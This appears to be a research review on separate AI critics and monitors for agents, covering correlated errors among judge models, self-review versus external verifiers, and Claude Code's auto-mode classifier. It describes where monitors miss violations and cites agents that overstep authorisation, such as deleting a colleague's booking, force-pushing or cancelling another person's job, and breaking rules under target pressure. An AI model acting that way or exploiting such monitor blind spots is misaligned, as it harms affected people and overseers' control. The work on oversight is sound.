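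The effect extended beyond the favouritism within model families that other researchers have found, to models from other developers that made similar mistakes. An office that wants a different perspective would do better to compare the models' past errors than to compare their developers.

Finding a critic whose errors differ from the agent's may also become harder as models improve. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those in its band from other developers. Models in the more accurate bands made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues' data show the same trend. Still, this is no reason to prefer a weak critic, because the share of violations that both agent and critic miss can't exceed the share the critic misses, however correlated their errors are.

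### Nine judges, two votes

Some developers use a panel of critics and take a majority vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models' main task, which tests logic and language rather than norms, was to decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already answered each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

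The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. To convert this into a number of votes, take $k$ judges whose errors have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation $\bar\phi$. The average of their errors has a variance of

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\left[1 + (k-1)\bar\phi\right]$$

With $n$ independent judges it would be $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent votes that the panel is worth:

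$$n_{eff} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

Adding judges soon stops helping. As $k$ grows, the effective number of independent votes, $n_{eff}$, approaches $1/\bar\phi$, which is about 2.6 here. Five of the nine judges together were already equivalent to an average of 1.96 independent votes. The full panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. On two other datasets the best judge beat the panel, but nobody could have known in advance which judge it would be.

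All nine judges agreed on 319 items, but they were wrong on 9.1% of them. Kohli estimates that the rate would have been about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. On 51 items, all nine gave a wrong answer, while independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Even a panel that lets any single judge block an action would have had no correct answer to rely on in those 51 cases.

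Model family made little difference here either. The two OpenAI judges had a correlation of 0.437 and the two from Meta 0.435, compared with an average of 0.389 for judges from different families. The highest correlation, 0.603, was between Claude and Gemini. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the remaining seven were equivalent to 1.93 votes, fewer than before. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456. Methods that weight the judges' votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy, except for an unstable one that helped on one dataset and did harm on another.

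### Shared misses on agents' actions

The evidence closest to norm violations comes from *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), which tested critics that read an agent's proposed action before it runs. The test set had 1,119 actions, including 560 that a critic should block, in areas such as credentials, databases and cloud systems. Most concern security, so they overlap only partly with office norms. Yang compared four language-model judges with a program that matches the action's text against 174 patterns.

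Two of the judges, Claude Haiku and Claude Opus, each missed 10.5% of the 560 dangerous actions. Of the 59 actions Haiku missed, Opus also missed 29, or nearly half. These shared misses were 5.2% of all the dangerous actions, compared with the 1.1% expected if the judges' errors had been independent. By the formula above, their error correlation was about 0.43.

The pattern-matching program was less accurate than either judge, with a miss rate of 13.4%. But the program and Opus missed the same action only 7 times (1.3%), close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. The correlation between the program's misses and those of any judge was close to zero. As in the last row of the earlier table, a mediocre critic helps because it makes different mistakes.

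Yang expresses this as a number of independent layers of defence. If $P$ is the share of dangerous actions that every critic misses and $g$ the geometric mean of their individual miss rates, then

$$n_{mult} = \frac{\ln P}{\ln g}$$

Two critics with independent errors would score 2. Pairs of language-model judges scored between 1.22 and 1.44, and pairs made up of the program and one judge scored between 1.86 and 2.09. These figures use a strict count, which does not treat sending an action to a human for review as stopping it.

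Whether another developer's model seems to help depends heavily on whether requests for human review count as catches. GPT-5.5 asked for review on 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, far more than the others. If those requests count, GPT-5.5 missed 1.4% of the actions, and it and Haiku missed 6 of the same ones. If they don't, it missed 9.8%, and the two missed 31 of the same ones. An office that counts these requests as protection therefore needs someone who will read them.

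Under the strict count, GPT-5.5 paired with a Claude judge scored 1.34–1.44, and two Claude judges paired together scored 1.22–1.32. Yang doesn't treat this as a clear advantage, because GPT-5.5's records were less complete and its verdicts came from larger batches. A DeepSeek judge with better records was tested on part of the collection. Paired with the other judges, it scored 1.26–1.34, almost the same as two Claude judges.

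Yang also measured how much a critic adds to three language-model judges. Again under the strict count, a fourth judge caught between 0 and 13 of the actions that the first three had let through, depending on which three came first. The program caught between 17 and 28. Adding patterns for cloud systems then cut the program's miss rate by a fifth, but the program caught no more of the actions that three judges had missed, because the new patterns covered cases that were already easy for language models.

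The program missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in one collection that its default patterns weren't written for. None of its patterns would detect that Anders owns a booking. Nobody in the experiment was trying to evade the critics, so the figures don't show how well the combination would withstand an attacker who knew the rules.

The judges in this experiment also read actions written by other people or models. It is unknown how the errors of an agent that is lenient towards its own actions would correlate with those of a separate critic.

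### Moral and safety verdicts

The dangerous actions Yang studied are fairly clear-cut, but many norms depend on moral judgment. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) asked people and models to judge 500 short moral cases, such as whether an excuse for not doing a duty is reasonable. Three people judged each case. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the human majority on 88–89% of cases, and they matched one another on 91%.

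The researchers didn't calculate an error correlation, but their averages allow a rough estimate. Every verdict was a choice between two options, so two models that both depart from the human majority must agree with each other. If each departs from it on 11.4% of cases and they disagree on 8.8%, then both depart from it together on

$$\frac{0.114 + 0.114 - 0.088}{2} = 0.07$$

or 7% of cases. Independent departures would give 1.3%. The implied correlation is about 0.56, which is higher than most of the figures for factual questions.

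These shared departures aren't all errors. The majority of three people can be wrong or hold one of two reasonable views, and then all three models will seem to make the same mistake. But the models also gave similar reasons. In cases of everyday morality, each person or model that judged an action wrong chose the principles it broke from a list of ten. The overlap between two models' choices averaged 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.42 between two people and 0.35 between a person and a model. Machidon and colleagues warn that these stated reasons may not have produced the verdicts.

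Other evidence suggests the models' values differ. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave models from most major developers a survey from moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into basic kinds such as care, fairness and loyalty. The models relied on different foundations from one another and from a representative sample of people, and the differences grew with capability. Models with different values can still reach the same verdict, just as someone who cares most about fairness and someone who cares most about loyalty can both condemn taking a colleague's room. They would be more likely to disagree about unusual cases, in which the foundations conflict.

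*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) compared the verdicts of several safety judges. Gemini and a small GPT model agreed on 63% of items, while the GPT model and Claude Haiku agreed on 88%. The researchers then reworded the safety policy and recorded which verdicts changed. In every pair of models, fewer than a fifth of the items that changed for at least one model changed for both. A second model could therefore be good protection against mistakes caused by a policy's wording.

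Two judges can disagree about borderline cases and still miss the same violation, such as bad investment advice. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges often gave contrasting verdicts on the same response. It also found that they were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, though better with explicit harms such as violence. In CoworkerBench, the models that approved of the advertiser runs missed the same violation of a workplace norm, though the sample covered only two days.

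### Shared training or hard cases?

An agent and a critic might both accept the deletion of Anders's booking for either of two broad reasons. The case may be hard, for example because the log doesn't show who made the booking, and then a sensible person could miss the violation too. Or both models may have learned from the same public text that an empty-looking room is free to take. More information would fix the first problem, but the second requires a critic that learned something different, or a written rule.

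It's surprisingly difficult to tell these apart. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, re-analysed the leaderboard data that Kim and colleagues had used, and one of them had worked on that earlier study. They allowed for difficulty with a standard model from educational testing:

$$P(\text{model } j \text{ is right on item } i) = \Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i)$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ is how easy the item is, $a_i$ is how sharply the item separates strong from weak models, and $\Phi$ turns the result into a probability. Any correlation that remains after this prediction may come from shared training. Much of the original correlation disappeared, and in some cases the remainder was slightly negative. Models had seemed to share errors largely because they failed on the same hard questions.

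But the difficulty estimates came from the models' own answers. If every model has learned the same falsehood, the question about it will look hard, and the results won't show the effect of shared training. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this by starting with only OpenAI models, which probably share much of their design and training, and found almost no excess correlation. When they added models from other developers, excess correlation appeared among the OpenAI models, because the others could answer some of the questions that had seemed hard.

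Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can explain any pattern of agreement. The data therefore can't show whether agreement reflects real sharing or only difficulty until someone decides what should count as difficulty. In the HELM data, they couldn't tell which explanation was right. In the more varied Hugging Face data, the models grouped more closely by developer and family than by their strengths in particular subjects, which is evidence of some real sharing.

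Kohli's study avoids the circularity by measuring difficulty by how much people disagree. By this measure, difficulty explained only 6.8% of the panel's lost accuracy, or 13.5% with a finer division of the items. Even on items on which at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 votes. This is fairly good evidence that the models share something that people don't. However, this measure would count an item as easy if people find it easy, even if it is hard for any system that learns from text.

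For dangerous actions, Yang measured a case's difficulty by how many of the other critics got it wrong. Difficulty explained between 31.8% and 61.8% of the excess shared misses, depending on which critics were included and how requests for review were counted. Yang concludes that the data don't determine this share and that the remainder isn't proof of a common cause. Yang found no evidence that commands hidden by encoding or similar tricks were more likely to fool two judges at once. If anything, they were less likely to, though very few cases tested this.

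A critic built differently from the agent may still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge, on grading work against written criteria. The two kinds of judge made correlated errors too, and the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident mistakes. Shared training was one possible cause. The judges might also have read the criteria too literally or not known the human graders' unwritten conventions.

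Unwritten conventions are the most likely source of shared misses in an office, and the office can test for this. It could collect violations that both the assistant and the critic accepted, add the missing facts or the booking policy to the log, and have both review the cases again. If they now flag the violations, they lacked information, and a third model given the original log would probably have missed them too. If they still accept the violations, the office needs a different kind of check, such as a fixed rule that only the owner can release a booking.

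## What does a separate reviewer catch that the agent's own checking misses?

Even a critic that shares many of the agent's blind spots can catch violations that the agent's own check misses. To measure how many, an experiment has to have both review the same pending actions under the same rules. *PolicyGuard* (2026) comes closest to this for norms. Its agents talk to users and change records under a written policy. In one condition, the software asked the agent to review each pending change using the policy and a checklist. In another, a separate verifier with the same policy and checklist had to authorise each change before it was made.

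The main score, PASS⁴, counts a task only if the agent succeeds in all four attempts. Self-review raised this score by 4 points, and the separate verifier raised it by 12. The variants scored the same on tasks that called for a change to a record, so the verifier's advantage came from the other tasks, presumably those in which the agent should have refused.

Ruling out better instructions and a different developer leaves the verifier's separate context and single job as explanations for the gap. The self-reviewing agent had the verifier's policy and checklist, and every model in the comparison was a GPT model. The researchers warn that another self-review prompt might do better, and they tested no verifier from another developer.

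Apart from *PolicyGuard*, the experiments that compare self-checking with separate review mostly measure task success, such as whether code works. Their results only partly apply to norm-following, because an agent can complete a task successfully while breaking a norm.

### Seventeen ways to check a coding agent

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these comparisons. A harness is the software around a model that supplies its instructions and tools and decides when to accept its work. The study tested 17 ways of building checks into a harness, with seven coding models. Each model had three attempts at each of about 30 tasks from Terminal-Bench, where agents work at a command line, and about 30 from SWE-bench Verified, where they fix real software issues. With no added checks, the models solved 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks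 and 70.9% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks.

Agents rarely checked their work unprompted. On Terminal-Bench, they ran a recognised check after only 6–14% of the turns in which they edited files. Five of the designs gave agents instructions at the start or reminders along the way, which helped a little on average. Eight others sent the agent a message when it tried to finish. In the last four, a separate critic started in a fresh context with the task description and access to the agent's live workspace. It ran its own tests and sent any objections to the agent, which then revised its work once.

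| Check near the end of the task | Terminal-Bench gain (points) | Cost | SWE-bench gain (points) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message asking the agent to recheck by running its work | +4.8 | 1.13× | +4.1 | 1.20× |
| Message that the task is "NOT complete" | +6.0 | 1.60–1.76× | +6.2 | 1.48–1.56× |
| Separate critic, four designs | +5.9 to +9.5 | 1.13–1.25× | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00–1.04× |

Costs are relative to a run with no added checks. The ranges for the "NOT complete" message cover all its versions. Agents also received both messages in the table when they had used 80% of their time, so that they could still make repairs.

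The critic's best result on SWE-bench, +6.6, is almost the same as the +6.2 for the "NOT complete" message, a difference of two or three runs out of roughly 600. Agents received that message whether their work was right or wrong. It stated that an automated check had found the task incomplete, but no check had taken place. So much of the critic's benefit on SWE-bench may come from making the agent work longer, though the critic achieved its result at about two thirds of the message's cost.

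The critic did clearly better on Terminal-Bench, but comparing the best designs slightly overstates its advantage. The critic design that gained 9.5 points there gained only 3.9 on SWE-bench, the smallest gain of the four. A developer choosing one critic for both kinds of work might prefer the design that gained 8.4 points on Terminal-Bench and 6.1 on SWE-bench.

Falsely telling an agent that its work is "NOT complete" looks like a bad way to check whether it follows norms. On Terminal-Bench, agents that received one version of this message then changed files in 86–96% of runs. An assistant that had correctly told Ruth no room is free would be told to keep trying, and pressure to meet a target led agents to break rules in ODCV-Bench. Even an honest request to recheck can do damage. After one such request, Kimi-K2.7-Code published test content to the websites it had just set up, left it there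 and failed the task. The separate critic had no permission to change the agent's work.

### A date in the wrong place

One Terminal-Bench task requires a search pattern that finds the last date on any log line containing an IP address. MiniMax-M2.5, working without added checks, assumed the date comes after the address. Its pattern passed all 39 of its own final tests but failed the benchmark's tests.

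In a run with a critic, MiniMax again declared that its pattern worked. The critic then tested the pattern on the line "logged 2024-05-20 from 192.168.1.1", got no match, and reported that the pattern failed when the date came first. MiniMax needed several attempts to fix the pattern, but the final version passed.

MiniMax was able to find the mistake on its own but lacked a reason to look again. In another run, the "NOT complete" message sent it back to write more tests, one of which put the date first, and MiniMax then found and corrected the same mistake without help. The critic's advantage was that it supplied the failing line, whereas the message didn't say what was wrong.

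A task can still fail after a critic raises a correct objection. GLM-5.2's critic confirmed that a program didn't finish cleaning up after a user cancelled it, but GLM-5.2 reached the 45-minute limit before it had repaired the program. Preventing a norm violation can be easier, since a critic that sees the agent is about to delete Anders's booking only has to block the deletion.

### Context, model and task at once

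The critic differed from the self-checking agent in several ways, and Zhang and colleagues changed them all at once. The fresh context alone could account for part of the gain, since it removes most of a model's leniency towards its own work. The critic was also always a different model, Qwen3.7-Plus, which none of the seven agents ran on. Neither the main experiments nor the appendices had a fresh copy of an agent's own model review its work.

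The critic also had a different task and much longer instructions. It had to list every requirement by importance, name the place where a solution that looks right could still be wrong, test each requirement by running the work, and treat anything unproved as unfinished. The self-checking agents got at most a short paragraph of instructions to run their work and fix what was broken. Nobody gave an agent the critic's instructions to apply to its own work, whereas *PolicyGuard* did give an agent its checklist to use that way.

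A critic that runs on the agent's own model could benefit from several of these differences. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains how:

- Several attempts at the same task can disagree, which points the critic to a specific discrepancy.
- A critic with finished work in front of it can give its whole attention to testing one claim.
- A targeted lookup can turn up evidence that the agent had the tools to find but never sought.
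- A checklist written by people, or learned from past failures, can name requirements that every attempt left out.

In Ruth's office, a second copy of the assistant's model could have just one job, to find out who owned each deleted booking and where that person agreed to give it up.

A result from Zhang and colleagues fits this account. They increased the number of critics from one to four, each in its own context, and sent the work back if any of them objected. Accuracy on Terminal-Bench rose from 62.7% to 65.8%. The extra critics used the same model, so they added only new contexts and more chances to object. Four successive rounds of review did about as well, at 66.1%, but required more work because the agent had to resume after each objection.

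A different model can catch problems that a self-audit misses, even when both follow the same instructions. *Gym-Anything* (2026), a system that turns ordinary software into practice environments for agents, provides a small example. A model wrote practice tasks, and then the same model and a different one audited them with identical prompts and checklists. For an investigative analytics program called Visallo, both audits found the main fault, that three of the five tasks relied on data that had never been loaded. The other model also found three problems that the self-audit missed, including instructions that gave the wrong location for a file, the desktop instead of the documents folder.

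Song had two models review about 600 lines of charting code. The reviewer using the same model that wrote the code reported 15 issues and the other reported 6, with 4 in common. The second model added only two findings, but one was a way to crash the program. The 11 issues that only the same-model reviewer reported were mostly subtle inconsistencies and breaches of coding conventions. Nobody checked which findings were real. If all of them were, replacing the same-model reviewer with the other would have lost more findings than it gained, and using both would have been best.

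### Did the critic go easy on its own family?

Two of the seven agents in the study by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3.7-Max and Qwen3.8-Max, are from the same model family as the critic. If the critic had been lenient towards them, they should have gained less from its reviews. The table shows the simple average of each model's published gains, in percentage points, across the eight designs with a message at completion and across the four with a critic.

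| Agents | Terminal-Bench, messages | Terminal-Bench, critic | SWE-bench, messages | SWE-bench, critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen models | +9.5 | +12.6 | 0.0 | +2.6 |
| Five other models | +1.4 | +5.7 | +3.6 | +6.5 |

The results show no real sign that the critic favoured the Qwen agents. Its advantage over the messages was about 3 points for the Qwen agents on both benchmarks, and for the others it was about 4 points on Terminal-Bench and 3 on SWE-bench. In the critic columns, the Qwen agents gained more than twice as much as the others on Terminal-Bench but less than half as much on SWE-bench. The messages produced the same reversal without any critic, so it probably has more to do with how the Qwen agents respond to a second chance on each benchmark. However, two agents and some 60 tasks would be too few to reveal a modest bias.

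One model can change these averages a lot. On SWE-bench, Kimi gained about 17 points from the critic and lost about 1 from the messages telling it to check again or carry on. The other four outside models gained 3.9 points on average from the critic and 4.9 from the messages, so a real review helped them no more than the messages did.

A third set of tasks, VisualBench, has the same weakness. Human raters compared games, animations and other visual work made with and without a critic, without knowing which was which. The net preference, the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, favoured the critic by 13.2 to 23.8 points. Much of that margin comes from Qwen3.8-Max, which had net preferences of 71 to 92 points. The average for the other six models is about 4 to 13 points. Qwen3.7-Max gained no more than 12.5 points, so being related to the critic doesn't explain Qwen3.8-Max's result.

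### Replacing the verifier in a spreadsheet agent

Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, tried the reverse experiment, in which the agent's own model took over from a separate critic. The system was Leni, a commercial AI business analyst made by Dastidar's company. It edits spreadsheets as follows:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 edits the workbook and saves it.
2. LibreOffice, an ordinary office program, recalculates every formula.
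3. A small model with about 4 billion parameters, trained for this job, compares the recalculated values with what the user asked for.
4. If it flags a problem, Claude Opus 4.6 makes a correction and the small model checks again.

The small model flagged 8 of the 40 wrong workbooks it checked, a miss rate of 80%, and none of the 357 correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 then repaired six of the eight. The repairs added 1.5 points to the system's score, while better prompts and other scaffolding had added 9.5.

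When Claude Opus 4.6 did the comparison itself, the number of rescued tasks fell from six to two. Dastidar made a similar swap on BullshitBench, a set of 100 questions built on made-up premises. A small model had been judging whether each premise was valid. After the swap, the share of false premises that the system rejected fell by 4–5 percentage points.

Dastidar's explanation is that the model tends to rationalise the cells it wrote. The measurements can't confirm this. Each swap was run only once, and the spreadsheet result rests on four tasks out of 400. Also, unlike Claude Opus 4.6, the small model hadn't written the workbook and had special training for the comparison. Dastidar acknowledges that separating these two effects would require a general-purpose model from another company as the verifier, which nobody has tried in this system.

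The small model isn't fully independent of the agent either, because Leni's developers trained it partly on explanations written by Claude Opus 4.6, the model whose work it checks. If independent training were what mattered, this verifier would be a poor example.

### An external auditor against "self-reflection"

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make a bolder claim for separate critics in *AgentForesight*. They trained a small Qwen model to follow teams of agents step by step and raise an alarm at the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction could have turned failure into success. The runs involved mathematics, coding and research questions, not norm violations.

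The main score, Exact-F1, combines the share of failed runs the auditor traces to the right step with the share of its alarms that identify the right step. The trained auditor scored 66.44, while a self-reflection baseline built on the same underlying model scored 23.38. *AgentForesight* presents this as direct evidence favoring an external auditor over self-reflection.

But no agent in the comparison reflected on its own work. The agents ran on GPT-5.4-mini, and the baseline was an untrained Qwen2.5-7B that judged whether each of their steps contained a critical error. Because the baseline was also an external critic, the comparison measures the effect of training. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same labelled examples brought the Qwen model to 60.98, closing most of the gap.

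The case against self-reflection therefore rests on arguments:

- Judging a run is easier than producing one, and a separate model can specialise in it.
- A model that reviews its own reasoning brings the same blind spots to the review.
- Constant reflection distracts an agent from its task and can lead it to undo correct work.
- Developers can replace or adjust a separate auditor without touching the agent.

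The last of these is a practical advantage that needs no experiment to confirm it. The point about blind spots is too strong as a general rule, because in ODCV-Bench, models condemned 83% of their own violations when they read the record afterwards, and MiniMax found its own mistake about dates when it checked again.

The false alarms in *AgentForesight* are more informative about separate critics. Leading models without special training raised at least one false alarm in many of the successful runs, from 43% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 86% for GPT-4.1. A critic that gives a verdict at every step has many chances to be wrong. If it wrongly objects to 5% of acceptable steps, independently each time, then over 11 steps the chance of at least one false alarm is

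$$1 - 0.95^{11} \approx 43\%$$

Fine-tuning reduced the small model's rate only to 37.9%, while the full training method reduced it to 2.4%. An office that simply asks another company's model to watch every step of Ruth's assistant can expect many interruptions.

The trained auditor was often late, too. It raised an alarm in 125 of the 163 failed runs, with 40% of those alarms coming at the decisive step and 58% afterwards. A late alarm may be soon enough to restart a calculation, but an alarm one step after the deletion is too late for Anders. The researchers rewound the 125 runs to the step the auditor had named and gave the agent the diagnosis. After that, 107 succeeded, though the researchers didn't test how many would have succeeded on a restart without the diagnosis.

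### The changes or the whole record

A separate critic can judge only what it sees. Zhang and colleagues gave some critics only the task and the agent's changes, and gave others the full trajectory too, including the agent's reasoning. They combined these two levels of information with two reviewing methods. A *task-first* critic bases its checks on the task's requirements, while a *claim-guided* critic also looks for assumptions and claims in the agent's work and tries to disprove them.

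| Critic | Terminal-Bench, changes only | Terminal-Bench, trajectory | SWE-bench, changes only | SWE-bench, trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-first | +6.9 | +9.5 | +6.6 | +3.9 |
| Claim-guided | +5.9 | +8.4 | +5.1 | +6.1 |

The trajectory helped both critics on Terminal-Bench. On SWE-bench, it helped the claim-guided critic and hurt the task-first one. The claim-guided critic's gap on Terminal-Bench is less certain than it looks, because Zhang and colleagues measured its changes-only version against a higher baseline than the others, and that version's final score was only 0.8 points below that of the version with the trajectory. On VisualBench, critics did better without the trajectory, by 21.2 points to 13.2, though the gap nearly closed when they had to look at the finished work. The trajectory also made the critic 29–43% more expensive on the two coding benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues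 recommend giving critics the task and the changes by default.

A critic sometimes needs to see more than the agent's edits. A command-line task may involve a running server or a deleted repository, which a list of edited lines might not show. The trajectory, the full record of the agent's actions and reasoning, also shows which checks the agent skipped. But it can mislead the critic because it includes the agent's own account of why everything is fine. If the critic accepts the agent's mistaken reading of an ambiguous request, it will test the wrong thing. Some developers therefore remove the agent's reasoning from what the critic sees.

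A record of the changes an agent made is rarely enough to judge whether it followed a norm. A calendar log, for example, doesn't show whether Anders had agreed. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested agents that couldn't see the facts that made an action a violation, and each model committed the violation in 54 to 59 of 60 risky cases. These results are for agents, but a critic with the same view would lack the same facts. Even the full record may not be enough. *RLVP* (2026) found that a critic using the same model as the agent could barely detect violations of rules that depend on earlier steps, such as reading a file before overwriting it.

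Besides the changes or the trajectory, it would be useful to show the critic records that the agent can't write. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) describes COVER, a system that turns written rules into automatic checks and accepts only information of this kind. If the assistant itself fills in a field saying that the owner consented, checking that field can't confirm that the owner did. COVER sends such cases to someone else to decide. For Anders's booking, the critic would need the calendar's own log of who made and deleted each entry, and the messages between Anders and the assistant.

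## How well do separate critics work in deployed coding agents?

Two widely used coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, now come with a separate critic that judges risky actions before they run. Both critics mainly enforce the norm that an agent shouldn't do more than its user authorised. Their error rates are therefore more relevant to norm violations than results from code tests and exam questions, although most of the actions endanger data and systems rather than something like a colleague's meeting.

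The critics review commands that people used to approve. Claude Code used to ask its user before running most commands, and users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic worried that people who approve so many requests stop reading them.

### How auto mode screens an action

Anthropic's replacement, *auto mode*, handles each action that the agent proposes as follows:

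1. Ordinary permission rules come first. Tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and text searches, go ahead, and so do specific commands that the user has approved in advance. Auto mode suspends any advance approval broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code.
2. File edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can review them later through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, outside services and file operations elsewhere on the machine.
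4. In its first stage, the classifier answers yes or no in a single token, under an instruction to err towards blocking. If it doesn't object, the action runs.
5. If it objects, the same model reads the same material again and reasons step by step before it gives a final verdict.
6. A blocked action goes back to the agent with the reason and an instruction to find a safer path. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

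The classifier is a language model, at first Claude Sonnet 4.6 and now Claude Sonnet 5 by default. Its long prompt lists more than twenty kinds of action to block and explains how to judge what the user has authorised. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" doesn't permit the agent to delete them in bulk.

One case that Anthropic adapted from its incident log resembles the deletion of Anders's booking. A user asked the agent to cancel "my job" on a computing cluster. The agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have been someone else's.

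Anthropic's current documentation lists a rule against deleting a resource that the agent didn't create in the session and the user didn't name. That rule would probably stop Ruth's assistant from deleting Anders's booking, but it wouldn't apply if Ruth had named the booking, even though the room was Anders's to give up. Auto mode mostly checks what the user consented to, and a colleague's consent matters only where a rule protects shared resources or other people's work.

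### Withholding the agent's explanations

The classifier reads the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions. It doesn't read the agent's messages to the user or the tool results. Anthropic removes the agent's messages so the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by writing that the user had implicitly approved the action. It removes the tool results mainly because hostile text can enter the conversation through them.

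Anthropic tried adding the agent's messages and the tool results to the classifier's input, but the classifier then did worse on a test set of real *overeager* actions, in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. Anthropic thinks a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent's framing less influence. When the classifier received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest violations, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for because it couldn't see their requests.

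These tests support the choice but don't show why it works. Anthropic published no figures for them. It also added the agent's messages and the tool results at the same time, so either could have caused the drop in performance.

Leaving out the tool results has a drawback, which Anthropic accepts. If the user never mentioned job "abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They told nine models whose jobs an agent was allowed to cancel, then showed them cancellations that identified each job only by ID. The models missed 60% of the forbidden cancellations without the earlier search results and 4% with them.

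In the calendar example, such a critic would see Ruth's request and a command to delete entry 4471, but not the calendar line that lists Anders as the entry's owner.

Anthropic has since made Claude Code itself check for unsaved work before a command that could discard it, and pass the result to the classifier. This gives the critic a fact about the situation without the agent's opinion of it. An office could similarly give its critic the name of a booking's owner.

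### Misreading what the user agreed to

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees and on 52 real overeager actions.

| | Ordinary calls blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms and more than doubles the misses. The 17% miss rate is a rough figure because it is based on only 52 overeager actions. Nine misses would produce it, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9% to 30%. An employee had refused each of the 52 actions or a later check had flagged it, so the set excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed, which a classifier may also be likely to miss.

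If one ordinary call in 1,000 were overeager, only about one block in six would be correct. Anthropic can tolerate this because the agent usually needs only one retry after a mistaken block.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified that the agent was about to do something dangerous, such as deleting something or force-pushing (overwriting the shared copy of a branch). But the user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), which doesn't mention force-pushing, or had approved a similar action earlier. The classifier treated this as approval without checking whether it covered the new action. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's prompt, but every change did more harm than good.

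Suppose Ruth had written "I really need a room at two, do what you have to". A classifier that makes this kind of mistake would detect that the assistant is about to delete a booking, but would treat Ruth's sentence as permission and allow the deletion.

Under the current rules, the user has to name both the action and whatever makes it dangerous, so "you can force-push" doesn't count as approval unless the user also names the branch. An approval normally covers one action. A user can also set a limit, such as "don't push", and the agent can't lift it by deciding that some condition has been met. But the classifier rereads these limits from the conversation each time, so they can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for users who need a firm guarantee.

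Delegation makes it harder to trace what the user authorised. When one agent hands a task to another, the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message in the second agent's conversation, so everything the first agent ordered looks as if it came from the user. Auto mode therefore checks the task at the handover, while the classifier's input still shows that the idea came from an agent.

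### People and the classifier on the same commands

Whether a 17% miss rate is good depends on the alternative. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, though nothing dangerous ever ran.

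The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved and allowed only 6 that they had refused. The rest of the table follows from those figures.

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
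| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

People caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier caught, but only 5% of those it missed. If their errors were unrelated, people would have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses instead of 6. So people are somewhat more likely to miss a command that the classifier also misses, even though a person is a very different critic from a language model.

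The error correlation here is only about 0.09, far below the 0.43 for two Claude judges reading dangerous actions. But people approved so many of the commands that the correlation couldn't have exceeded 0.14, however closely the classifier's misses matched theirs, so the overlap is larger than it looks from the 0.09 figure. The overlap could also depend on a few odd commands, since Anthropic doesn't say how many different ones the testers saw.

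In this study, adding a tired human to the classifier would have stopped only six more commands, 943 instead of 937. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The study's human baseline is weak, though, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so people evidently push back when the question seems worth their attention. "Clearly dangerous" commands also give a classifier little opportunity to misread consent, which is its usual mistake. Anthropic concedes that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every command carefully.

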